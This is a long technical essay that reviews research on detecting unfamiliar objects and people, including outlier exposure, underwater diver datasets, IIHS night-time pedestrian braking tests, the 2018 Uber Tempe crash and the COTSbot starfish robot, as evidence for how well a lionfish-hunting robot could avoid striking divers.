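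Background swapping has limits under water. A diver cut out of a picture taken near the surface keeps the reds that would have faded at 15 metres, so the diver looks wrong when pasted onto a deeper reef. The method also removes only shortcuts in the background, so a network can still recognise divers by their tanks.

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use backgrounds in another way, without making new pictures. They noticed that unfamiliar images often have the same kind of background as the training images, such as branches behind a bird. Their method takes a trained network and looks at the features it computes for each small area of a training picture. If an area gives the correct class a probability below a limit (0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for larger sets of classes), the method treats it as background. Further training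 then reduces the strength of these features:

L = L_CE + λ × average of max(‖z‖ − μ, 0).

L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss, z is the feature vector for a background area, ‖z‖ is its length, and μ is the length below which there is no penalty. After this training, unfamiliar images also produced weaker features, and Ye and colleagues report that their method detected such images better than earlier methods did.

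The selection rule is risky for a diver class. If the network doesn't recognise a gloved hand at the edge of a picture, it will assign "diver" a low probability there, and the method would treat the hand as background and weaken the features that respond to it. Ye and colleagues designed the method for classifying whole pictures, where losing a hand matters little, but a veto may have to recognise a diver from the hand alone.

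### Training on one set of outliers and testing on another

Negative examples can protect against things that are not among them. The best-known evidence comes from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They trained image classifiers with an additional set of outliers, pictures of things outside the classifier's categories, and tested them on other sets of outliers that they had kept separate. For K categories, the loss is

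L = −ln p(correct) + λ × [ −(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k ].

The first part of the loss applies to ordinary training pictures and the second to outliers. The second part is smallest when the network gives all categories the same score. With ten categories, it is 4.15 for an outlier that gets 0.91 for one category and 0.01 for each of the others, and 2.30 if the scores are equal. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ, the weight on the second part, to 0.5 for images.

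They then treated a picture as a probable outlier if its highest category score was low. The table gives the share of ordinary pictures that this test wrongly rejected when they set it to catch 95 percent of outliers.

| Training pictures | Without outlier exposure | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% |
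| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% |

All five results improved, most by a lot. The house-number network was trained with only natural photographs as outliers, yet it became better at rejecting emojis and letters from street signs. This is the strongest reason to think that training on pictures of some divers could protect others who look different.

The outliers for the first three networks came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection gathered from the web. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the pictures that also appear in the CIFAR collections, but a collection of that size presumably still contains images similar to almost anything in a test. When they used distorted, noisy images as outliers instead, the network quickly memorised the noise and became no better at detecting new outliers. A few hundred pictures of divers from one resort vary little, and in that respect they are more like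 the noisy images than like 80 Million Tiny Images.

Like other negative examples, outliers can only make the robot less likely to mistake an unfamiliar diver for a lionfish. They do not stop the robot from shooting at a real lionfish beside the diver.

### Outliers in object detectors

Unlike classifiers, detectors can treat outliers as background. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, fine-tuned three types of detector, including the fast YOLO type, to return no box for pictures of other things that shared general characteristics with the targets. If the target were lionfish, these pictures might show scorpionfish and feather stars. False detections on unfamiliar objects fell by 72 to 91 percent, depending on the detector and the collection it was trained on. A YOLO detector trained on street scenes was among those with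 the largest drop.

The method works by lowering "objectness", the detector's estimate that part of an image contains any object worth reporting. This is very effective at reducing false targets, but in many detectors all classes depend on the same estimate. If an unfamiliar diver resembles the outliers more than the divers in the training set, the detector may stop drawing a box around the diver. A team that uses this method for lionfish should measure recall on divers before and after applying it, preferably on divers unlike those in its training pictures.

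Wu and colleagues also found labelling errors in the usual tests. In pictures that were supposed to contain none of the target classes, up to 13 percent of the objects did belong to one, such as a car in a picture labelled as having no cars. Each time a detector correctly found such an object, the test counted it as an error. If footage labelled as free of lionfish actually contains 100 of them, a detector with 50 percent recall is wrongly given 50 errors, and a better one with 95 percent recall is given 95. Some detectors therefore perform better than their published results suggest.

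In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure and Transfer Learning*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) added a class for unfamiliar objects to the detector instead of teaching it to ignore them, which is much better suited to a veto. A language model listed 90 things that would be unusual in a street, an image generator painted them into street photographs, and another program checked the results and drew boxes around the objects. This gave 10,702 pictures with 82,197 ordinary objects and 15,604 unusual ones. The tests used real photographs of objects on roads.

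| Test collection | Ordinary detector | VOS | Detector with the new class |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 25.5% | 2.9% | 85.2% |
| RoadAnomaly | 60.9% | 39.8% | 57.3% |
| LostAndFound | 28.7% | 17.3% | 64.6% |

The figures are the shares of unusual objects found. For the ordinary detector, the researchers counted any detection as a find, whatever its label. VOS, an earlier method, judges whether a box contains something unfamiliar after the detector has drawn it, so it misses any object the detector doesn't box. In RoadAnomaly, the ordinary detector found slightly more unusual objects than the new method, but it raised 6,772 false alarms compared with the new method's 1,222.

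Twenty of the 90 painted objects were things that also appeared in the tests, and this overlap could have explained the results. When Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 and trained again, one detector's overall score fell by at most 1.5 points out of 100. Another lost 3.6 points on LostAndFound, but it lost 4.1 when they removed 20 unrelated objects instead. The variety of the painted objects seems to have mattered more than whether they matched the test objects.

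Surroundings did affect the detector's performance. RoadObstacle and the training pictures both show the road from a vehicle, with small objects lying on it. RoadAnomaly uses pictures from the web, some showing a flock of sheep, and the detector missed more than two fifths of the unusual objects in them. An object on bare asphalt also stands out more than a diver against coral.

Adding the new class lowered the scores for the ordinary classes. The pedestrian score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 42.3 to 41.4. Rarer classes lost more, with bicycles down by 3.5 points, so the score for a diver class could fall too. Using only a quarter of the painted objects gave most of the benefit and reduced the average drop in the ordinary classes from 1.7 points to 0.4.

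On RoadObstacle, the detector made 474 correct detections of unfamiliar objects and 471 false ones. If it were used to veto strikes, about half of its vetoes would be needless. That would be a much smaller problem for a lionfish robot than for a car that brakes each time.

Small teams face a further difficulty because they usually fine-tune a ready-made detector on few pictures. *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) tested several fine-tuning methods with only a few examples per class, then mixed in many pictures from other settings that contained no targets. Accuracy dropped with every method, which the paper takes as a sign that fine-tuned detectors tend to be overconfident. Training in stages and combining the outputs of several parallel decoders reduced the problem but did not remove it.

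### Checking for the unfamiliar at run time

A team can also leave the training unchanged and add a check that runs while the robot works and blocks the spear if the input looks unlike the training data. The simplest check rejects any picture whose highest score is low. This cannot catch the diver in the soft suit, because that diver scored 0.998. Other checks compare the network's internal features for the new picture with those for the training pictures. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* uses a second model because detectors' own scores are overconfident. An image generator fills in the detector's box to match its label, and a large disagreement between the two models suggests an unfamiliar object.

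*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 22 checks for unfamiliar objects, none of which requires retraining the network. Its 3.1 million pictures, in 444 classes, come from a prototype industrial machine that photographs small objects such as nuts, grains and glass as they fall past a camera. The networks learned to sort certain foods and were right 93 to 96 percent of the time. The table shows how many unfamiliar objects got past the best check, GRAM, which examines how the network's features vary together, and how many got past the simple check on the network's highest score.

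| Check, and share of proper items it keeps | Other foods and food waste | Non-food objects | Unrelated photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, 95% | 35.7% | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| GRAM, 99% | 54.6% | 36.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest score, 95% | 68.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% |
| Highest score, 99% | 87.8% | 82.5% | 75.8% |

When set to keep 99 percent of the proper items, the best check stopped every unrelated photograph but let through more than a third of non-food objects. Even at the 95 percent setting, some mistakes were hard to understand. In one test, 90.6 percent of wood pellets and 57.6 percent of cigarette ends passed as almonds. These pictures all have the same blue background and steady lighting, conditions never found on a reef. Larger networks had no clear advantage, and Krumpl and colleagues conclude that the problem remains unsolved.

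How well a check performs also depends on the pictures used to set its threshold. Wu and colleagues found unlabeled camels and penguins in pictures that researchers had used for this purpose. When a check correctly rejected a camel that the detector had mistaken for a target, the calculation counted the rejection as an error. This led the researchers to set a looser threshold, which let more unfamiliar objects through.

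A person in an unusual state is particularly hard to flag as unfamiliar. Researchers usually define "unfamiliar" by kind, as when a network trained on almonds is shown a cigarette end. A diver lying motionless on the sand is a familiar kind of object in an unfamiliar state for a detector trained on swimming divers. The neoprene, tank and fins may all produce familiar features, so the check flags nothing, even though the diver score has dropped because the training pictures showed people stretched out in open water. One task in ICONIC-444 did test familiar things in an unfamiliar state, using outliers that were largely damaged or spoiled versions of foods in the training pictures. Its results contribute to the first column of the table, where the checks did worst.

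A run-time check may also miss a diver because of which part of the picture it covers. If it covers only the box the robot is aiming at, and that box contains an ordinary lionfish, the shot goes ahead. If it covers the whole picture, a diver's dim shoulder behind a coral head changes the features very little. Checking every box doesn't help if the robot has not drawn one around the diver. A run-time check is therefore a weak safeguard for a person the robot has missed, although it could be useful for stopping the robot in water unlike any in its training pictures.

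### Reading a gap in training as a warning

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, addresses unfamiliar things differently, by changing what a machine infers from its instructions. It considers a robot that plans its movements to collect as much reward as possible. A designer writes the reward with certain surroundings in mind and may leave out anything absent from them.

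In the paper's example, the designer wants a robot to reach a target, preferably along dirt paths rather than across grass. The designer doesn't consider lava, but the robot is then sent to a place that has it. If the robot follows the reward literally, it drives straight across the lava, because the reward includes no extra penalty for doing so.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, instead of as a complete statement of it. Let v be the weights the designer wrote for the different kinds of ground, w the weights that express what the designer really wants, and M the surroundings the designer had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

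P(w | v, M) ∝ P(v | w, M) × P(w).

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, judged by the true reward. Since that environment has no lava, the robot's behaviour there is equally good whatever value the true reward assigns to lava. The written reward therefore provides no information about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

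That uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the robot's reward, the short route across one square of lava takes 3 steps, and the detour takes 9. The robot treats −20, 0 and +20 as equally likely values for the lava. Their average is 0, so the short route has an expected value of −3 and the detour −9, and a robot that maximises expected value still crosses. The method therefore also makes the robot risk-averse. In the worst case the short route is worth −23 and the detour still −9, so a robot that compares worst cases takes the detour. In the paper's simulations, robots that planned this way avoided lava far more often than those that took the reward literally.

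The equivalent for the lionfish robot would be a rule that treats anything the training pictures did not cover as a possible person. A team could teach the detector to recognise ordinary reef contents, such as coral, rock, sand and common fish, and let the robot fire only if everything near the line of the spear belongs to one of these classes. The diver in the soft striped suit would then block a shot at a nearby lionfish even if the detector did not recognise a diver. This caution is easier for the robot than for a car on a motorway, because not firing is nearly always safe and the car has no equally harmless action.

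This rule would make the robot hold fire very often, especially on a reef with species its developers did not photograph. It also works only if the robot detects that something unfamiliar is there. In the simplest version of the example, the robot could tell lava from grass and was uncertain only about lava's value. If a detector labels a diver's shoulder "rock", the robot has no such uncertainty to act on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a harder version, in which the robot had to infer the type of ground from raw measurements, but they used a small simulated grid, far simpler than a camera image of a reef.

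## How well detectors find people in unfamiliar conditions

A diver detector that works in a clear pool may do much worse on a silty reef, and a car that slows for a pedestrian in dark clothes may hit one in a reflective jacket. Few researchers have measured such drops in performance under water, but testers have measured many on roads.

### What water does to the picture of a diver

Ismiroglou, Bengtson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Aesthetics* that water absorbs light, which makes a picture darker and shifts its colours, and that particles in the water scatter light. Scattering blurs outlines by spreading the light from an object over a wider area of the camera's sensor. It also sends stray light into the lens, which adds a milky haze to the whole picture. Sediment drifts in clouds, so a diver's legs may be sharp while the head and arms are blurred.

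Engineers usually describe such a picture with a simple formula that covers absorption and the veil but leaves out the blur:

I = J e^(−βd) + B (1 − e^(−βd)).

I is the brightness the camera records, J the brightness the object would have without water in between, B the brightness of open water, d the distance in metres, and β the rate at which the water weakens light. Subtracting B from both sides gives

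I − B = (J − B) e^(−βd),

so the difference between a diver and the water behind them shrinks exponentially with distance.

Suppose a camera records brightness in 256 steps, and a black wetsuit differs from open water by 60 steps at zero distance. The table shows how many steps of that difference remain for three invented values of β. It also gives the width of the view at 60 degrees, the camera angle assumed earlier for the WPI harvester.

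| Distance | Width of view | Clear water (β = 0.2) | Hazy water (β = 1) | Murky water (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.6 m | 54 | 36 | 22 |
| 1 m | 1.2 m | 49 | 22 | 8 |
| 2 m | 2.3 m | 40 | 8 | 1 |

In murky water the robot never gets a good picture of a whole diver. At half a metre the wetsuit stands out well enough, but only an arm or a shoulder fits in the picture. At 2 metres the whole diver fits, but differs from the water by a single step in pixel value, which camera noise will probably hide. Holding fire for a minute after detecting a diver, one of the remedies for a narrow view, therefore does little if the robot could not detect the diver on the way in.

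A lamp changes the colours again. Suppose red light fades with β = 0.4 per metre. Daylight that reaches a red wetsuit 10 metres down keeps only e^(−4), or about 2 percent, of its red, so the suit looks nearly black. Light from a robot's lamp half a metre away travels only 1 metre to the suit and back, and keeps 67 percent of its red. From 3 metres away, it keeps 9 percent. The suit therefore changes from nearly black to red as the robot approaches. The lamp also lights up particles in front of the lens, and the nearest particles look brightest.

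Divers also wear different suits, hoods and fins, and some carry cameras, nets or spare tanks. Unlike pedestrians, they can appear at any angle in the image, including upside down, because both the diver and the robot can turn in any direction.

### Robots that follow a diver

Much of the research on detecting divers is for robots that accompany people under water. In *Towards a Generic Diver-Following Algorithm*, Islam, Fulton and Sattar (2018) of the University of Minnesota wrote software that lets an existing underwater robot keep a diver in the middle of its camera image and swim after them. They trained its diver detectors on 30,000 images that several research groups had collected in pools, lakes and oceans with different robots, cameras and divers. They tested the detectors on 2,200 images from separate field experiments.

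This split is fairly demanding because nearly identical frames from one dive cannot end up in both the training and test sets. The researchers don't say whether the test also involved new pools, new stretches of sea or new divers. The most accurate of their five detectors reached a mean average precision of 71 out of 100, but took about two seconds per image on the robot's own processor. A smaller network of their own design reached 54 and processed nearly seven images a second. These scores combine precision and recall, so readers can't tell from them how many divers the detectors missed.

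During the field trials, a diver swimming close to the surface kicked up a cloud of bubbles, and the detector's confidence stayed below 0.5 for 27 images in a row, or about four seconds at seven images a second. The robot drifted off course and lost the diver. A spear-carrying robot with a diver threshold of 0.5 would have been allowed to fire during that time, even if its rule required ten consecutive images without a diver. A lower threshold might have helped, since some of the weak detections could still have counted.

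Two years later, the same laboratory published a much larger collection, called VDD-C. *An Analysis of Deep Object Detectors for Diver Detection* (de Langis, Fulton and Sattar, 2020) describes about 105,000 images taken from videos, with a box drawn around every diver. About 16 percent of the images came from pools, and the rest from dives off Barbados. The researchers took 20 images from each second of video, so the whole collection covers less than an hour and a half of footage, and each image looks much like the next.

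They also removed stretches of video that were badly blurred or otherwise degraded. This is reasonable for training, but it also removes from the test the conditions in which a detector is most likely to miss someone. They do not say whether images from the same site, dive or diver appear in both the training and test sets.

### What happened when the test images came from elsewhere

In a rare comparison, de Langis and colleagues trained seven detectors on VDD-C and again on the laboratory's older Deep Diver Dataset (DDD), then tested every version on both datasets. DDD has only 6,011 training images, and most of them show a single diver swimming away from the camera.

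The table gives average precision for divers, out of 100. A detection counts as correct only if the overlap between its box and the one a person drew is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

| Detector | Trained on DDD, tested on DDD | Trained on DDD, tested on VDD-C | Trained on VDD-C, tested on VDD-C | Trained on VDD-C, tested on DDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD (MobileNetV2) | 85.9 | 69.1 | 82.4 | 90.1 |
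| SSD (MobileNetV3-Small) | 83.9 | 60.2 | 81.4 | 60.2 |
| SSD (MobileNetV3-Large) | 89.8 | 77.0 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| YOLOv2 | 87.8 | 76.3 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| YOLOv2-Tiny | 82.0 | 66.5 | 72.7 | 63.5 |
| YOLOv4 | 91.6 | 70.5 | 83.7 | 81.4 |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | 84.4 | 75.6 | 81.9 | 92.2 |

Every detector trained on DDD scored 9 to 24 points lower on the VDD-C images than on DDD images. Some of the drop occurs because the VDD-C images are harder, not because they are unfamiliar. Comparing detectors on the same VDD-C test images controls for difficulty, and those trained on DDD still scored 6 to 21 points lower than those trained on VDD-C.

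In the other direction, four of the seven detectors did better on DDD after training on VDD-C than after training on DDD itself, probably because VDD-C has far more images and more angles of view. The other three did 10 to 24 points worse. A larger and more varied collection is clearly worth having, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular detector will work well on images from another collection.

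YOLOv4 scored best of the seven detectors when the researchers trained and tested it on DDD, but the same version scored only fourth best on VDD-C. A team that chooses a detector by testing it on its own footage may well choose the wrong one for another reef.

These figures could understate or overstate the risk a lionfish robot poses to divers. Both collections come from one laboratory and contain pictures from pools and the sea, so accuracy would probably fall further in an unfamiliar estuary. On the other hand, the test counts a badly placed box as an error even though it would still trigger a veto, so some of the lost points reflect errors that would not endanger a diver.

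De Langis and colleagues found that a large share of the divers the detectors missed were cut off by the edge of the picture or overlapped another diver. This does not show that the detectors missed cut-off divers more often than others, because cut-off divers may have been common in the videos. Still, if a robot fires from half a metre, most of the divers it photographs will be partly outside the picture.

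Other collections are also biased towards divers who are cooperating with a robot. *CADDY Underwater Stereo-Vision Dataset for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) offers about 12,700 stereo images of divers swimming freely in front of a robot, along with pictures of hand signals. *Underwater Human-Robot and Human-Swarm Interaction* (2024), a review of the field, describes SCUBANet, another collection for robots that work with divers. Such pictures do not typically show people who have not noticed the robot, such as a diver bending over a coral head.

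Collecting better data is slow. *Semantically-Aware Diver Activity Recognition Framework for Effective Underwater Multi-Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), which tests software that recognises what divers are doing, attributes this to safety concerns, logistics and the approvals needed for trials with people. Its test set has 30 video clips. The software did noticeably worse at recognising a diver who was busy or interacting with the robot than at recognising most other activities. Recognising an activity is harder than finding a person, but divers near a lionfish robot would often be busy or interacting with it.

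### Murky water in a tank

Annotators cannot label a diver they cannot see in the image, so ordinary test sets tend to leave out the worst cases. A recall of 95 percent may therefore mean that the detector found 95 percent of the divers that an annotator could see.

Ismiroglou and colleagues fixed rocks, rubbish and other objects to a LEGO baseplate at the bottom of a tank of water, mounted four cameras around it, and added oat milk in stages until the water was opaque. Nothing moved, so they could outline the objects in the clear pictures and use the same outlines for the cloudy ones. They repeated this for 33 arrangements at ten levels of cloudiness, which gave 1,320 pictures. They then used 25 of the arrangements to train three programs to outline objects, and the other eight to test them.

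All three programs did worse as the water became cloudier, even when their training had included equally cloudy pictures. Adding such pictures did improve the results in medium and heavy cloudiness, so unfamiliarity was part of the problem. The rest was that the water had destroyed information, which no training can restore. The wetsuit, for example, differs from the background by less than one step of brightness.

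Including the cloudiest pictures in training lowered scores on clear pictures, more in some programs than in others. Programs trained only on cloudy pictures could do worse even in cloudy water. The researchers think that clear pictures help a program learn what objects look like. A team preparing for silty reefs should keep its clear photographs of divers and measure recall separately at each level of cloudiness.

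Many teams make murky pictures on a computer, with a formula like the one above. In the experiment, the three programs still outlined many objects precisely in such pictures, although standard measures rated the pictures as worse than pictures of real murk. Blurred outlines did more damage than loss of contrast, and the simple formula leaves out blurring. A diver detector that passes a test on artificially hazed photographs could therefore still fail in real silt.

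The oat milk test took place in a tank rather than on a reef, and its objects were neither divers nor moving. *OceanGym* (2025) trained detectors in a simulated underwater world, built for testing AI systems, and tried them on real sonar images. The detectors helped with some objects that the simulation contained but generalised poorly to objects it did not. Neither study moved a detector from one natural site to another, as a lionfish robot's owner does whenever the boat anchors somewhere new.

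### Finding divers with sound

Sonar could detect a diver in water too silty for a camera. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SonarVoxNet*, used a recent type of sonar that produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. They recorded divers for two hours at Blue Grotto, a spring in Florida, and divided the 37,010 frames into 36 scenes. They trained the detector on 21 scenes, used 7 to choose among versions and tested it on the remaining 8. The test scenes were new to the detector but came from the same spring, so the results don't show how well it would work in other waters.

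About a third of the divers were upright, a third were lying flat and a third were somewhere in between. Detectors developed for the laser scanners on cars are built on the assumption that people stand up, so the boxes they draw can turn only around a vertical axis. That assumption is harmless on a pavement, but it reduced accuracy under water. Park and colleagues found that letting the box turn in every direction mattered more to accuracy than the choice of network.

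Part of this improvement may not matter to a veto, though, because the test judges a detection by how well its box fits. An upright box around a tilted diver can count as a failure, but a robot that holds fire whenever it detects a diver would still do so.

It is less clear that the sonar detector would find a hand beside a fish. The software sorts the points into cells 10 centimetres wide, 10 centimetres deep and 50 centimetres high, so a forearm fills only a few of them. The annotators marked a partly recorded diver only if they could reliably tell it was a diver, so training would have treated an unrecognised hand as background. Sonar therefore looks most useful for detecting a whole diver at a distance, where the camera shows almost nothing in murky water.

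### Reflective clothing on a dark road

Tests of cars with automatic emergency braking better show how a complete system responds to an unfamiliar-looking person. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, drove three 2023 models at 25 miles per hour towards an adult-sized dummy crossing a dark track. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports the results for four outfits: all black, all white, black trousers with a reflective jacket, and all black with reflective strips on the arms, legs and joints, in a pattern like that on road workers' clothes.

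The table shows how much speed two of the cars, driving with dipped headlights, lost on average before reaching the dummy. Lux is a unit of illumination, and US federal guidance recommends 20 lux for crosswalks.

| Car and added light | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
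| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips like those road workers wear to be noticed by drivers. A human driver recognises the strips' moving pattern as a walking person, but they apparently confused the cars' sensors, and IIHS does not know why. Over all the runs, the Honda hit the dummy 84 percent of the time and the Mazda 88 percent. The third car, a Subaru Forester, hit it once, after slowing by more than 80 percent.

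More light did not always help. The Honda slowed less for white clothing at 20 lux than at 10, and the Mazda's results with white clothing declined slightly as the light increased. A developer who tested only the darkest and brightest conditions could miss a worse one in between. IIHS does not state how many runs each figure is based on, so the small differences may be due to chance, but chance is a poor explanation for the row of zeros for reflective strips.

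The Honda had earned the second-best grade, "advanced", in the institute's regular night-time test, in which the dummy always wears a black shirt and blue trousers. Because the test used only that outfit, it did not reveal that the car failed completely with another. Similarly, a diver detector can score well on images from its own collection but worse on images from another.

Published tests seem to push manufacturers to improve. When IIHS introduced its night-time rating, only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top grade and more than half got a basic score or no credit, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022). In night-time tests by AAA, the American motoring organisation, cars avoided the pedestrian in none of the tests in 2019 and in 60 percent in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. The effect of high-visibility clothing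 in those tests ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

Detection also varies with skin tone and age. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern found that standard detectors did worse on pedestrians with darker skin. Xinyue Li and colleagues later reported in *Bias Behind the Wheel* that pedestrian detectors missed children more often than adults. Weather causes further misses, as the experiments with artificial fog showed. A scuba diver's suit covers most of the skin, but a snorkeller's skin is often bare, and children snorkel over the same shallow reefs where lionfish live. A diver detector needs a separate test on each of these groups, because overall recall would hardly change if it missed every child.

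### The woman with the bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a 49-year-old woman as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a laser scanner, eight radars and eleven cameras, with no reported faults. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had recorded and found that the car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact.

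| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
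| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software had a "pedestrian" label but never applied it, because a person walking beside a bicycle in the middle of a road matched other labels better. The system tracked an object until the crash but labeled it wrongly, whereas the detector returned nothing for the diver behind the coral. A veto triggered only by the label "pedestrian" would have failed in both cases.

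The changing labels also disrupted the program's predictions of where the woman would go. The program predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the label changed. After each change, it treated a woman who was steadily crossing the road as something that had just appeared and was not moving. Even a stable "pedestrian" label might not have been enough, because the program did not assign people away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing, although it could sometimes infer that goal from their speed. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

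When the software first changed its label to "bicycle", the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact. At that speed, it could have stopped in about 42 metres within the braking limits Uber had set. By the time the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, gentle braking could no longer prevent the collision. The software then delayed braking for one second, which Uber had built in because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to step in, but she had been looking down, with a television programme playing on her phone.

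Uber afterwards made two changes to the software, neither of which required better recognition of pedestrians. The changed software keeps an object's history when the object's label changes, and it brakes as hard as its limits allow even if it cannot avoid the collision.

A lionfish robot could easily have the same trouble with a diver who is holding an underwater scooter or a large net. If the detector labels this diver "diver" in three images out of ten and "other" in the rest, a rule that checks only the last image before firing will let the shot through 70 percent of the time. A program that tracks the object across all ten images and holds fire once any of them has been labeled "diver" will block the shot. Holding fire for any large moving object near the line of the spear, whatever its label, would be safer still.

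Uber's one-second delay also resembles the WPI harvester's firing sequence, during which the controller did not act on new information for up to 5.3 seconds. A pause for checking is a good idea on a robot as long as it delays the shot, but Uber's pause delayed the safe action.

### From the road to the reef

As these results show for other machines, a striking robot can fail to detect people who are obvious to a human, and nobody reliably predicts which people it will miss. The particular numbers don't carry over, because reflective strips may confuse a Honda's sensors for reasons that have nothing to do with an underwater camera, and a detector for divers will have weaknesses of its own. A dive operator who hands out bright vests to protect customers from a lionfish robot should first test the vests with that robot.

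Cars also have advantages that the robot lacks. Finding people is one of the main tasks of a car's detector, and its developers can draw on enormous amounts of street footage and combine cameras with radar and sometimes laser scanners. Divers are a secondary class for a lionfish robot, and a student team may have a few hundred pictures of them. In the motoring organisation's latest night-time tests, well-funded systems with a dedicated test programme still hit the dummy in two runs out of five, so a small team has little reason to assume that its own detector will do better in unfamiliar water.

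Because the robot can wait, its developers can tolerate far more false alarms than Uber could, and so can use a much lower threshold for detecting people. In the murkiest water, though, the detector may miss a person at any threshold, and the robot should then stop hunting.

In the road tests, IIHS put a dummy in front of a complete car and recorded whether the car slowed, so the result depended on the sensors, the detector, the rules and the brakes together. The Minnesota studies measured detectors, or how well a robot followed a diver. None of the diver studies or WPI reports described here measured how often a veto stopped a machine from striking when a diver was present. The closest equivalent to the IIHS test would be to remove the spear, place a diver or a dummy near a lionfish, vary the suit, position and kind of water, and count how often the trigger still fires.

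## Machines that kill pests: safeguards and field results

Two Australian machines, a robot submarine that injects starfish and a box that squirts poison at feral cats, have killed pests outside the laboratory. The starfish robot finds its targets with a detector trained on pictures, as the WPI harvester did, but its developers have published little about its mistakes. The cat device originally used no trained detector, and ecologists have recorded how it responded to tens of thousands of passing animals, vehicles and people.

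### A robot that injects starfish

Crown-of-thorns starfish eat coral and account for an estimated 40 percent of the lost coral cover on the Great Barrier Reef. Queensland University of Technology (QUT) built COTSbot to kill them. The robot searches just above the reef for up to eight hours and carries enough bile salts for about 200 injections. QUT (2015) planned for it to remove most of the starfish and for divers to remove the rest a few days later.

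The project's early software was meant only to find starfish, because killing one then took up to 20 injections. *Toward robust image detection of crown-of-thorns starfish for autonomous population monitoring* (Clement, Dunbabin and Wyeth, 2005) describes work on this task. Matthew Dunbabin's first detector identified starfish by their spiky texture and was about 65 percent accurate, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers article *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*. The detector was hard to improve because some corals are also spiky, and the starfish often sit among them.

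Dunbabin and Feras Dayoub then trained software to recognise starfish by shape, structure and colour. Dayoub collected hundreds of pictures from YouTube and other websites, but most were flattering shots meant for tourists. The team therefore put cameras on the equipment of working divers, whose footage showed starfish in their natural settings. Web photographs of divers probably have the same fault. Developers who need pictures of a forearm half a metre from a spear will have to mount a camera on the robot and ask divers to work around it.

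For indoor tests, the team put 3D-printed starfish on an artificial reef, but the detector rejected them. It did much better with flat stickers made from the divers' photographs, and the needle punctured the vinyl floor many times. The detector therefore probably relied more on colour and surface detail than on solid form. Anyone who tests a veto with a dummy diver should check that the detector responds to the dummy as it does to a person.

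### What the 99 percent measured

IEEE Spectrum's *Poison-Injecting Robot Submarine Assassinates Sea Stars to Save Coral Reefs* put the detector's performance at "well over 99%." ASME later reported 99 percent accuracy for the robot after several hundred runs. Neither article gives the number of test pictures or separates missed starfish from wrong identifications. IEEE Spectrum's article appeared the month before a 2015 conference, so its figure probably predates the first trial on living starfish, which QUT had planned for late September. In the team's published laboratory tests, a robotic arm moved a camera over life-size pictures of starfish. IEEE Spectrum's figure is therefore unlikely to be a rate of correct injections on a reef.

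The meaning of an error rate also depends on whether it counts images or injections. Dunbabin told Vision Systems Design that COTSbot processes more than seven images a second (*Autonomous underwater vehicle designed to destroy harmful starfish successfully deployed*, 2016), or about 200,000 in eight hours. A 1 percent error rate would mean about 2,000 misclassified images in one outing if it counted images, or two wrong injections out of 200 if it counted injections.

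In Australian Geographic's *New killer robot set to destroy pests on the Great Barrier Reef*, Dunbabin said the goal was to avoid mistaking another creature for a starfish. That goal concerns false targets rather than failures to detect people. Neither QUT's announcement nor the ASME article mentions an image class for divers or reports the number of mistaken injections.

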